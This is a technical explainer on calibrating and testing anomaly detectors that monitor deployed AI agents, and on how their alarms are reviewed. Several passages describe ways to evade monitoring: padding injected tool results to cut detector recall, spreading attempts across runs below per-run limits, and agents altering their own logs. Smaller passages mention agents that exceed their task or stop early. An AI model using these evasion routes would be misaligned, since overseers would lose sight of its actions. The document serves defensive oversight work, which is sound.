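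Using a recent language model does not remove the problem. Abbasi and colleagues also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, a prompt that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 31.3% on another. At a base rate of 0.01%, even with the better result, only about 1 alarm in 430 would be correct.

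Much lower alarm rates are possible. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months, from tens of millions of trajectories. This is at most 1 alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about 7 a day, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI said the monitor had caught every case that employees reported separately. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees and the monitor may have missed the same cases.

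### Adding a second check

A common remedy is to have a slower, more careful check, such as an LLM judge, examine only the runs the first detector flagged. Suppose this second check has a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then 4,860 × 0.01 = 49 false alarms remain, along with 9.1 × 0.95 = 8.6 correct ones. About 1 alarm in 7 is now correct, and staff have 57 runs to review instead of 4,869.

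This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so that the second is as reliable on the acceptable runs flagged by the first as on acceptable runs in general. But the acceptable runs that the first check flags are the most unusual ones. For example, a sequence detector and a judge may both flag the first referral to a new department, even if it is correct.

If the false alarms of the two checks have a correlation of ρ, the share of acceptable runs that trigger both is

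F₁F₂ + ρ√(F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂))

With ρ = 0.21, this is 0.5%. About 500 false alarms then remain instead of 49, and fewer than 2% of alarms are correct.

A correlation of that size is realistic for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten LLM judges which of two answers was better and found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21 between their errors. By their formula, *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5. Three stronger judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing between two answers is a different task from reading an agent's log, so the correlation for two agent detectors could be higher or lower.

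Taking the second judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as models become more capable. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, pairs of a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, though the small judges were also much less accurate. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two types it compared shared many errors, so using one after the other gained little.

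A second check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent of the first. If the first detector flags the order of a booking agent's calls, the second could search the database for the reservation. The operator can measure the dependence by running the second check on 300 known false alarms from the first. The second check should flag about 3 of them if the two are independent, or about 31 if their correlation is 0.21.

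### Working back from review capacity

If staff can review 50 runs a day out of 100,000, the detector can flag 0.05% of runs. The false-alarm rate also has to be about 0.05%, because nearly all the runs are acceptable. When nothing is urgent, staff can sort the day's runs by anomaly score and read the top 50. A live alarm can't wait for the end of the day, so the operator picks the threshold that would have flagged about 50 runs a day in recent weeks.

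*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states this rule formally as choosing the threshold *t* that maximises R(t) subject to F(t) ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm budget. It also notes that a budget across all runs doesn't limit the false-alarm rate within each group of runs. If 10% of the research agent's tasks are surveys and all 50 false alarms fall on them, the false-alarm rate for surveys is 0.5%. Staff might then stop taking survey alarms seriously.

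A review budget determines how many runs staff review, but not how many anomalies they find. Advani published no recall for Trajectory Guard at a false-alarm rate as low as 0.05%. Even if the detector caught every anomaly, 40 of the 50 runs reviewed each day would be acceptable.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector whose threshold let it flag 10% of good runs. If 1% of runs were failures, at most about 9% of the runs it flagged would be failures, even if it caught every one. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace the review.

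### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

An operator who can hire more reviewers needs to know how many are worth paying for. If a review costs *c* and catching an anomaly saves *L*, reviewing a run is worthwhile when its probability of being anomalous exceeds *c*/*L*. For a $10 review and a $5,000 loss, the threshold is 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

The next table compares the total daily cost of three thresholds, counting both reviews and missed anomalies. The loose threshold is Trajectory Guard's. The other two are invented: one has a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a recall of 40%, and the other has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 70%.

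| Threshold | Reviews | Missed | Cost at $500 per miss | Cost at $5,000 per miss | Cost at $50,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54 | 6 | $3,540 | $30,540 | $300,540 |
| Middle | 1,007 | 3 | $11,570 | $25,070 | $160,070 |
| Loose | 4,869 | 0.9 | $49,140 | $53,190 | $93,690 |

Each threshold gives the lowest cost for one of the three losses. An agent may need more than one threshold, since a wrong payment costs more than an unnecessary search. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every anomaly and act in time to prevent the loss.

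*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the two extremes of acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. An agent's operator could similarly let a run continue after a first alarm as long as its actions are reversible, and stop it after a second alarm.

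### Ranking against held-out normal runs

The operator can also set the threshold by comparing each new run with *n* acceptable runs that played no part in building the detector. The comparison gives a number known as a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out runs scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

For a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the detector raises an alarm when *p* is at most 0.0005. With *n* held-out runs, the lowest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so the operator needs at least 1,999 runs. With exactly 1,999, a new run triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than all of them.

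The rate of 0.05% is an average over the sets of runs that the operator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how the true rate varies from one set to another, especially when sets are small. With 1,999 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.999¹⁹⁹⁹) that the true rate is above 0.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day. With 19,999 runs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score and the chance falls to about 0.5%.

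The scores also have to be finely graded. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested an agent monitor with a false-alarm limit of 10%, and in 25 of 48 trials the monitor never raised an alarm. It sorted runs into a few risk levels, and too many successful runs had reached the highest one. If 12% of successful runs share the top score, the monitor can stay within the 10% limit only by flagging nothing.

More importantly, the method assumes that future runs will resemble the held-out ones. Xie argues that this is hard to justify for a deployed language model, partly because the documents it retrieves change and providers update the model. Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of changing tools by fixing each detector's threshold on runs with familiar tools, then hiding the tool names to imitate a completely new set. The false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the statistical model and from 4.5% to 74%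 for a network that reads the order of calls. Most operators change only a few tools at once, but they should still check the alarm rate after each change.

Some operators may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of good runs flagged. The false discovery rate is the expected value of the first share. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to control it with conformal p-values, even though the p-values depend on each other because they all use the same held-out runs. The standard procedure sorts the day's *m* runs by p-value and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th lowest p-value is at most *kq/m*, where *q* is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then flags the *k* runs with the lowest p-values. With 100,000 runs and *q* = 50%, flagging ten runs would require p-values of 0.00005 or less, and therefore at least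 19,999 held-out runs.

### Repeated checks and many metrics

A detector that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm during one run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any point in a safe sequence. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor for tool calls that leaked information used a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. It raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes. The figure would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes.

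For a run of 20 independent checks to have a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, each check would need a rate of 0.0025%. But since false alarms cluster, this is stricter than necessary. A better method is to set the threshold using the highest score from each held-out run.

Metrics multiply in the same way. Suppose an operator has 1,000 agents, tracks 20 metrics for each and reads them all every hour. At the three-sigma false-alarm rate of 0.27%, that gives

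1,000 × 20 × 0.0027 = 54 false alarms an hour

That is almost 1,300 a day. If the metrics are independent, 73% of the agents will have at least one false alarm each day.

To reduce the total to one a day, the operator could widen the limits to about 4.75 standard deviations. A metric that jumped by three standard deviations would then take an average of 25 hourly readings to raise an alarm, instead of 2. The calculation also assumes that metrics follow a normal distribution even in its extreme tail, which real metrics seldom do.

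Grouping related alarms loses less information. Correlated metrics produce the same average of 54 false alarms an hour, but the alarms arrive in bunches. If all 20 metrics of an agent always moved together, the alarms would come from about 3 agents an hour instead of 53, and one message per agent per hour would be enough. Grouping across agents also helps, since a failure at the model provider could raise every agent's error rate at once.

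### Why detectors miss anomalies

Some anomalies would go undetected at any reasonable threshold, because the detector uses the wrong evidence. In The Indian Express, Chetan Arora named four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is especially likely to miss. These are the first four rows of the table.

| Cause | Change to the detector | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, persistent attempts | Keep a running total across runs and compare it with a fixed baseline | Legitimate drift adds up too |
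| Coordination within a group | Compute features over all agents, such as how many contact the same new address in an hour | Some of the agents may belong to other organisations |
| An agent altering its own logs | Record calls at the gateway or on the host, and raise an alarm if the agent's log disagrees | Some actions may bypass both recorders |
| A permitted tool put to an unintended use | Check the arguments, and give a judge the task and the specification | The judge makes mistakes |
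| An agent stopping before the task is done | Check the outcome, for example in the database | Some tasks have no outcome that a program can check |
| An attacker controlling a feature the detector uses | Remove the feature or limit its influence | The detector loses some useful evidence |
| Harmful behaviour in the baseline | Check runs against the written specification | The specification may not cover it |

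An agent that spreads its attempts across runs can stay below any per-run limit. Suppose a portal usually denies an agent access once every two days, and the agent starts getting two denials a day, each in a separate run. A rule that requires three denials in one run will never raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) that subtracts an allowance of 1.1 from each day's count will grow by 0.9 a day and pass a limit of 5 on the sixth day. The operator has to keep this sum for each agent and site across runs, without resetting it when a run ends.

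Arora sees no good solution yet for coordination between agents that belong to different companies, because half the activity takes place on someone else's system. He also warns that an AI system watching other agents rarely gets clear instructions on what to look for. This matters most when an agent misuses a permitted tool, because the call is normal and only its purpose is wrong.

Agents that stop early leave little evidence in the log. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents whose failures raised no error and ended in a fluent reply. In 89% of 596 failures, they could find no action that had made the goal unreachable. Most of these agents had stopped or handed the customer to a human. A detector that compared the text with successful runs had an AUROC of 55%, barely better than guessing. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model used as a judge labelled 99% of all runs as failures,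 so its verdicts did little to separate failures from successes. Lowering the threshold on either detector would mostly add false alarms.

An attacker can also evade a detector by changing the features it relies on. Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors that relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker can change by planting text in them. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced the statistical model's recall from 77% to 3%, and reduced recall for the network that used the order of calls from 68% to zero. The researchers didn't test whether the longer attacks would still work against the agent.

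The rest of the monitoring process can fail even when the detector works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a monitor that reviews each action before the agent takes it and sends suspicious ones to a person. It warned that an action might never reach the monitor, or that the reviewer might wrongly clear it. The success rates of these steps multiply, so if 98% of harmful actions reach the monitor, the monitor flags 91% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged actions as harmful, the process catches about 80%.

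Most of the changes in the table add another detector with its own false alarms. If five detectors equally share a capacity of 50 reviews a day, each can flag only 0.01% of runs. It therefore makes sense to start with checks that seldom fire on acceptable work, such as comparing the gateway's log with the agent's, and leave most of the reviews for checks that require judgement.

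## Testing a detector before relying on it

An operator needs a detector's recall and false-alarm rate to set a threshold, and usually takes both from a published test. Depending on how researchers built the test set, these figures can be much better than those the operator will get in practice.

### How researchers built the test sets

Real failures with reliable labels are scarce, so researchers manufacture most of them.

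| Test set | Normal runs | Abnormal runs | Source of the abnormal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajBench | 31,742 | 31,742 | Good runs with an inserted fault |
| Trajectory Guard's main test | 1,000 | 836 | Good runs to which GPT-5 added bad steps |
| RAS-Eval, as used for Trajectory Guard | 0 | 3,802 | A security benchmark |
| Who&When, as used for Trajectory Guard | 0 | 184 | Failure logs from multi-agent systems |
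| TraceAegis-Bench, for each of two agents | 1,300 | 300 | Improper requests and altered tool responses |

TrajBench is the dataset used in *TrajAD*. Liu and colleagues started with 37,625 expert runs and kept the 34,436 that a validator model judged to be logically sound. They changed one step in each, usually in the middle, and had a strong language model continue the run in a way that fitted the mistake. This worked for 31,742 runs, which were paired with their originals to make a dataset of 63,484 runs. When annotators reviewed 500 samples, they agreed with 96.2% of the labels for the type of anomaly and 94.5% of those for its position. The labels are therefore reliable, but agents may not make the same mistakes by themselves.

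Some of the inserted faults may be easy to recognise. To imitate an agent that keeps going after finishing its task, the researchers put a "Task Completed" signal in a tool's result and told the model to ignore it. A rule that flagged any step after this signal could catch these runs without using any information about the task.

The pairing may also have inflated the scores. Liu and colleagues held back 10% of the samples from each task for testing, but they don't report whether they kept pairs together. If they drew samples individually, about 90% of the test runs had a near-copy in the training data, and the detector could have identified some faulty runs because it had memorised the originals. This probably made little difference to detection, because F1 was almost as high on a domain absent from the training data. Localisation was 14 points lower there, and memorised pairs could explain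 some of that gap.

For Trajectory Guard, Advani asked GPT-5 to add one to three steps that looked plausible but made no sense in context. The corrupted runs therefore tend to be longer than the originals. In the published examples, a four-step plan becomes six steps and a two-step plan becomes four. A detector could improve its score just by counting steps, and Advani didn't test a baseline that used only length. The runs used to set the threshold came from the same GPT-5 process, and Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity.

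RAS-Eval and Who&When reduce that risk because GPT-5 didn't write their failures, but they contain no normal runs, so they could only be used to measure recall. Pooling them with the main test wouldn't have helped much, because 4,822 of the 5,822 pooled runs would be abnormal, and a detector that flagged every run would get an F1 of 0.91.

A different problem with TraceAegis-Bench is that *TraceAegis* doesn't state which normal runs Liu and colleagues used for testing. The published accuracy implies that they used 300. With DeepSeek-V3, the clinic test produced 289 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. The accuracy would be (289 + 290)/600 = 0.965 with 300 normal runs, which matches the published figure, but (289 + 1,290)/1,600 = 0.987 with all 1,300. The purchasing results also fit a test on 300 normal runs.

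The other 1,000 runs were presumably used to build the profile of normal behaviour, but neither the paper nor its appendix confirms this. If any runs were used both to build the profile and to test the detector, the published false-alarm rate is too low, because the structural check can't flag a run whose order of calls is already in the profile.

According to the appendix, the researchers made some of the abnormal purchasing runs by telling the agent to send the equipment division a request for a service. This tests whether the detector can detect a misrouted request, but an agent following a bad instruction may behave differently from one that has made its own mistake.

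### Trying simple rules on the test set

Testing a very simple rule can reveal such flaws. *CatchBench* includes a test made by inserting one fault into each of 188 clean coding runs. In the clean data, every action on a file is linked to the previous action on the same file, and both kinds of inserted fault break this link. A rule that checks for broken links finds the altered step in all 188 runs and flags none of the clean originals. A detector could therefore do well on this test and still be unable to find natural faults.

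Another of its tests is to identify which of an agent's permitted tools are unnecessary for its task. In 340 of the configurations, the only necessary tool was listed first. Flagging every tool except the first gave an F1 of 1.000 on these, compared with 0.990 for an LLM judge. On configurations from another source, the same rule scored only 0.446.

Before trusting a test set, an operator can try a few simple rules on it, such as flagging every run, flagging the longest runs or searching for a keyword. If one of them does nearly as well as the detector, the detector's score is weak evidence that it can recognise anomalous behaviour.

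### Point adjustment

Tests on metric time series must account for anomalies that last for many readings. Suppose a runaway loop keeps an agent's call rate high for 100 minutes, with one reading a minute. A detector that raises a single alarm in the fifth minute is useful, but scoring each reading separately gives it 1 hit and 99 misses.

Point adjustment counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading within it. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces the practice to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues, and gives an example in which the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

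A detector can easily hit a long stretch by chance. One that flags 1% of readings at random has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of hitting a stretch of 100 readings. The table shows its expected results on a series of 10,000 readings that contains five such stretches.

| | Scored reading by reading | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal readings credited, of 500 | 5 | 317 |
| Normal readings flagged, of 9,500 | 95 | 95 |
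| Precision | 5% | 77% |
| Recall | 1% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Researchers have known for years about problems with the tests used to evaluate anomaly detectors. In 2021 Wu and Keogh criticised the popular test data and offered the UCR Anomaly Archive instead, a collection of 250 time series with one anomaly each. In 2022 Kim and colleagues showed that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reproduced the effect on artificial data, where random scores reached an F1 of 0.891.

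Current practice is better but still mixed. Many researchers now use the TSB-AD benchmark, whose main measure is VUS-PR. VUS-PR averages the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold, over several widths of a tolerance zone around each anomaly, so an alarm slightly before or after the labelled stretch gets partial credit. *LEAP* (2026) uses VUS-PR as its primary measure, partly because that measure agreed best with human judgement in the benchmark's own evaluation. *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment, while *ExCal* (2026) still reports a point-adjusted F1 among its nine measures.

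Lyu tested whether random scores could also do well on the newer measures. The table shows the share of UCR series on which the best of several random attempts scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. Affiliation F1 scores alarms by how close they are to a real anomaly, and VUS-ROC is the version of VUS-PR based on AUROC.

| Measure | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
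| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With only one anomaly per series, the AUROC of a random score varies widely around 50%, so enough attempts will eventually produce a high AUROC. A researcher who trains a detector with many random seeds and publishes the best result benefits from the same effect, so Lyu recommends publishing the result of a single run or disclosing the number of attempts. Precision is much harder to raise by luck, because only about 0.34% of the readings in a typical series are abnormal.

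A wide tolerance zone around a short anomaly lets imprecise alarms raise a detector's VUS-PR score. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that a random detector's average score rose from 0.03 with no zone to 0.16 when the zones could be up to 128 readings wide. Their alternative, AutoVUS, chooses a zone for each anomaly by comparing the detector with a random one. A random detector scores 0.04 on it. AutoVUS is too new to have had much independent testing.

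These measures help researchers compare detectors, but they don't give an operator the false-alarm rate at a threshold chosen in advance. VUS-PR doesn't use a single threshold, and the F1 scores in TSB-AD use one chosen with the test labels, which an operator won't have for future data. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) describes the procedure, which tries 1,500 thresholds on each test series and keeps the best result.

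Point adjustment also ignores delay, since an alarm in the last minute of a 100-minute loop gets as much credit as one in the first. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (Gim and Min, 2023) proposes reducing the credit for late alarms. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another variant, which counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm occurs within its first *k* readings. If *k* is 10, the random detector's chance of success on each stretch falls from 63% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

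### Null tests

A null test runs the detector on an unchanged agent. If the detector is meant to find changes in behaviour, every alarm in this test is false.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a null test to check a method for measuring changes in a model's tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources than its task needs. Two versions of a model answer the same questions, another model classifies the answers, and the method compares the shares that are acceptable. In the null test, each of 40 model set-ups answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On the questions about self-interest, the share of acceptable answers still typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two sets of answers.

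If the method calculates its 95% confidence intervals correctly, about 2 of 40 should exclude zero by chance when nothing has changed. The actual numbers were 2 for self-interest, 1 for accepting human oversight and 0 for refusing harmful requests. If 10 had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow, and an operator relying on them would have investigated many changes that had not happened.

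Kaplan tested chat models, but the procedure is easy to adapt to agents. The operator runs the saved tasks twice without changing anything, uses the first set of runs as the baseline and gives the second set to the detector. Someone still has to read any individual runs it flags, because an unchanged agent can make real mistakes. Repeating the test on another server is also worthwhile, because Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A null test on a single server would miss this variation.

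A detector that never raises an alarm would pass every null test, so the operator also needs to test it on known changes of different sizes. Kaplan made such changes by training a model on medical advice and varying the share that was harmful. For an agent, the operator could add an unnecessary file read to 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of runs and see which changes the detector finds.

The smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose the research agent tries another route after a denial in 10% of its runs, and the operator compares 300 runs from before an update with 300 from after. The standard error is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/300) = 2.4 percentage points, so the smallest detectable change is about 7 points. If the test finds no change, the rate could still have risen from 10% to 15%. Halving the smallest detectable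 change to 3.5 points would take four times as many runs.

### How many runs a test needs

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is *F*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent normal runs is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A detector that raises no false alarms in 300 normal runs could still have a false alarm rate of about 1%. For an operator with 100,000 normal runs a day, that would mean 1,000 false alarms a day. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed to be 95% confident that the rate is below a given limit.

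| Limit | If the test has no false alarms | If it has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The runs used to set the threshold don't count towards these totals, because the operator chose the threshold to give few false alarms on them. Repeated runs of the same task count for less than runs of different tasks. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks done ten times each, and false alarms on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The runs then give about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent runs, so even if none of them raises a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Kaplan's confidence intervals are computed by resampling whole questions for a similar reason, since answers to six paraphrases of one question are not independent.

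The same arithmetic applies to recall. If a detector catches all of 20 known failures, its true recall could still be as low as 86%.

### A test plan

Before testing, the operator should finalize the detector and its threshold, and write down which results would be good enough. Otherwise the operator may be tempted to keep adjusting the threshold until the detector passes, which is the same mistake as publishing the best of 41 attempts. The tests below go roughly from what the detector can find to what it will cost to run.

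1. Test it on natural failures, such as past incidents and runs that users complained about. These can be much harder to detect than inserted faults. In *CatchBench*, the best AUROC on 660 customer-service runs, 363 of which had failed, was only 66.5%, compared with 61.9% for a method that used just the size of the run and counts of events. Failures in coding runs were easier to detect, with an AUROC of 82.8% for G-Safeguard. Past incidents are a biased sample, since somebody noticed them, so the operator should also have people read some runs at random.

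2. Run it at a realistic base rate. The simplest way is to let it read all of the agent's ordinary work for a while, recording its alarms without acting on them. This will include strange but legitimate requests that nobody would think to put in a test set. It probably won't include enough real anomalies to measure recall, so the operator should combine the false-alarm rate from this test with the recall from the first one to estimate precision.

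3. Leave out a whole type of task. If the research agent does lookups, surveys and translations, the operator can build the baseline without translations and then test the detector on them. All versions of a task should stay on the same side of the split, including copies with inserted faults. The false-alarm rate on the missing type shows roughly what will happen when users ask for something new.

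4. Change the model version and repeat the saved tasks. An alarm here isn't necessarily false, because the new version may behave worse, so somebody has to read a sample of the flagged runs. The operator should test every reasoning setting that the agent might use. When Kaplan trained a model on advice that was 75% harmful, its answers on self-interest were about as acceptable as those of a model trained only on good advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. A test with reasoning on would have missed this.

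5. Report long runs separately. If 5% of runs have more than 100 steps, a test with 300 normal runs will include only about 15 of them. Even if none of the 15 raises a false alarm, the rate for long runs could be as high as 18%. The operator should therefore collect extra long runs instead of waiting for enough of them to turn up in a random sample.

6. Measure the delay between the first bad step and the alarm. The operator can replay a recorded run one step at a time, giving the detector only what it would have known at that point. *CatchBench* does something similar with partial runs. After the first quarter of a coding run, a detector that uses the dependencies between steps had an AUROC of 74%. On the customer-service runs, no method reached 70% at any stage. The average delay matters less than the share of alarms that come before the first action the agent can't undo, such as a payment.

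7. Count the false alarms per day, after grouping related ones, and compare the total with the number that staff can review. The test should cover at least two weeks, because weekends and month-ends may bring different work. The operator should look at the worst day as well as the average. Even if false alarms are independent and average 50 a day, some days will have more than 60, and one provider outage could cause many more. For a detector that is supposed to be nearly silent, two weeks is a short test. If it raises no false alarms in 14 days, the true rate could still be about one every five days.

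## Investigating alarms in deployed systems

Testing gives an operator a rough idea of how many alarms to expect. Somebody then has to investigate each one, decide whether the agent did anything wrong and choose how to respond. Google, Snowflake and OpenAI have described systems that raise such alarms about deployed agents. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show that misbehaviour can go unrecognised for weeks, even when some alarms go off.

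### From unusual session to finding

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, so only customers who had applied could use it. Google Cloud describes three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model reads those sessions, gives a verdict on each and explains it in plain language.
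3. For cases that need a closer look, the system examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the catalogue each time, until it has retrieved everything.

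Suppose this takes 50 calls because the catalogue has 5,000 items, and the agent averages 3 calls per session with a standard deviation of 2. The session is then 23.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the statistical layer will flag it. A rule against repeated calls would miss it, because each call has a different starting point and gets a different result.

The language model then reads the whole exchange and identifies systematic scraping, although the agent caused no errors and broke no explicit policy. The system reports a "resource exhaustion" finding with Critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool, checking authorisation before allowing bulk access, and raising an alert when somebody pages far into the catalogue.

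Google also sells a more traditional detector, which looks for known signs of attack such as connections to malicious addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

### What the reviewer needs

Google Cloud's reference documentation defines the score attached to a finding as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. A true anomaly can still be harmless. The same 50 calls could come from an employee doing the annual stock count or from a customer copying the catalogue for a competitor. If the user had only asked whether one item was in stock, the agent would have gone far beyond its task without the user intending any harm. The reviewer needs four kinds of evidence to tell these cases apart.

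| Evidence | Question for the inventory alarm |
|---|---|
| The request | Did the user want the whole catalogue or one item? |
| The authority | May this user see the whole catalogue, and did anybody approve bulk access? |
| The ordered actions | Did the agent go straight through the list, or only after a refusal? |
| The effects | Did the list leave the company, and did the calls slow the service for others? |

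The cloud data company Snowflake drew up a similar list after reviewing its alarms. It plans to put ownership, authorisation, requested scope and effect at the top of the evidence before escalating a case. Its detector splits long sessions into overlapping pieces but keeps each event's original identifier, so a reviewer can trace a finding back to the log entries behind it. The detector also counts an empty or garbled answer from the language model as a failure, never as a "harmless" verdict.

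It's probably best to read the request before the detector's explanation. A reviewer who first sees "systematic scraping" in the explanation may look for evidence of theft and overlook the note approving a stock count.

Reviewers can also check whether the probabilities are accurate. Of 200 findings scored at about 95%, roughly 190 should turn out to be true anomalies. If reviewers confirm only 120, the score is still useful for ranking alarms, but nobody should treat it as a probability. Separately counting how many were harmful would show how far the score can guide decisions about blocking users.

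### Choosing a response

The Indian Express lists several responses to an alarm: blocking an action before the agent takes it, pausing the agent, revoking its access, or passing the decision to a person. The choice depends on what the reviewer knows so far.

| What the reviewer knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is permitted but unusual, and its effects are reversible | Let the run finish and read the log afterwards |
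| Nobody can tell whether the agent had permission | Pause the agent and ask its owner |
| The agent broke its specification | Stop it, revoke the access it misused and save the evidence |
| The effects reached another organisation | Do all of this and tell that organisation |

Timing limits these choices. Google's system works outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop the request it is analysing. A developer can have the agent's software look up findings and block later calls if the severity and probability are high enough. But if each inventory call takes a second, the agent will copy the catalogue in under a minute, possibly before the system reports a finding. A limit of ten calls per session at the tool gateway would stop the agent after 1,000 items, but it would also interrupt the stock count.

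Operators need a default for alarms that are still unclear when they have to decide. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the default it adopted for its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who receive a page can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default will sometimes stop good work, which is easier to accept for a test than for a service with customers waiting.

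### Feeding the verdict back

A reviewer's verdict on an alarm should lead to some change, but rarely to the threshold. If the reviewer finds that the inventory session was a stock count and adds it to the baseline as a normal run, the detector will be more likely to pass the next competitor who copies the catalogue, because the calls are identical. The baseline has to include the condition that made the session acceptable, such as the user's role or an approved request for a stock count.

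| Verdict | What to change |
|---|---|
| Authorised work | Record the condition that made it acceptable, and compare later runs under that condition |
| Confirmed misbehaviour | Keep the run out of the baseline, save it as a test case, and repair the agent's instructions or permissions |
| The specification doesn't cover it | Have the owner decide, and add the case as a worked example |
| Not enough evidence | Leave the baseline alone, and start logging whatever was missing |

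Google's customers can't yet write such conditions themselves. Help Net Security reports that Google is working on detectors that customers can define in ordinary language and fixed rules, then test on past traffic.

At Snowflake, reviewers must give a reason for every verdict, and nobody can overwrite a verdict. Someone who disagrees adds a new entry. Because the original verdicts are kept, an operator could measure how often reviewers make mistakes, for example by giving a second reviewer 50 dismissed alarms without the original verdicts and counting how many that reviewer confirms.

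Verdicts exist only for runs the detector flagged, which seriously limits their value as training data. A detector trained on them may raise fewer false alarms, but it will learn nothing about the misbehaviour it misses.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake's staff reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in a fixed set of internal data.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
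| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore at least 3.4%, and would be 8.0% if both candidates and all 26 unresolved sessions were genuine. Reviewers read about 27 authorised sessions for every session they confirmed as genuine.

Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work whose steps resemble those of an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. This is a reason to be cautious about acting automatically on a finding like Google's, with its 95% probability.

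The review can't establish the detector's recall, because nobody reports looking for bad sessions among those the detector didn't flag. Recall would be 50% if the detector missed 21 bad sessions and 10% if it missed 189. The review also can't establish the false-alarm rate, which depends on the total number of acceptable sessions. The 561 false alarms would be 5.6% of 10,000 acceptable sessions but 0.056% of a million.

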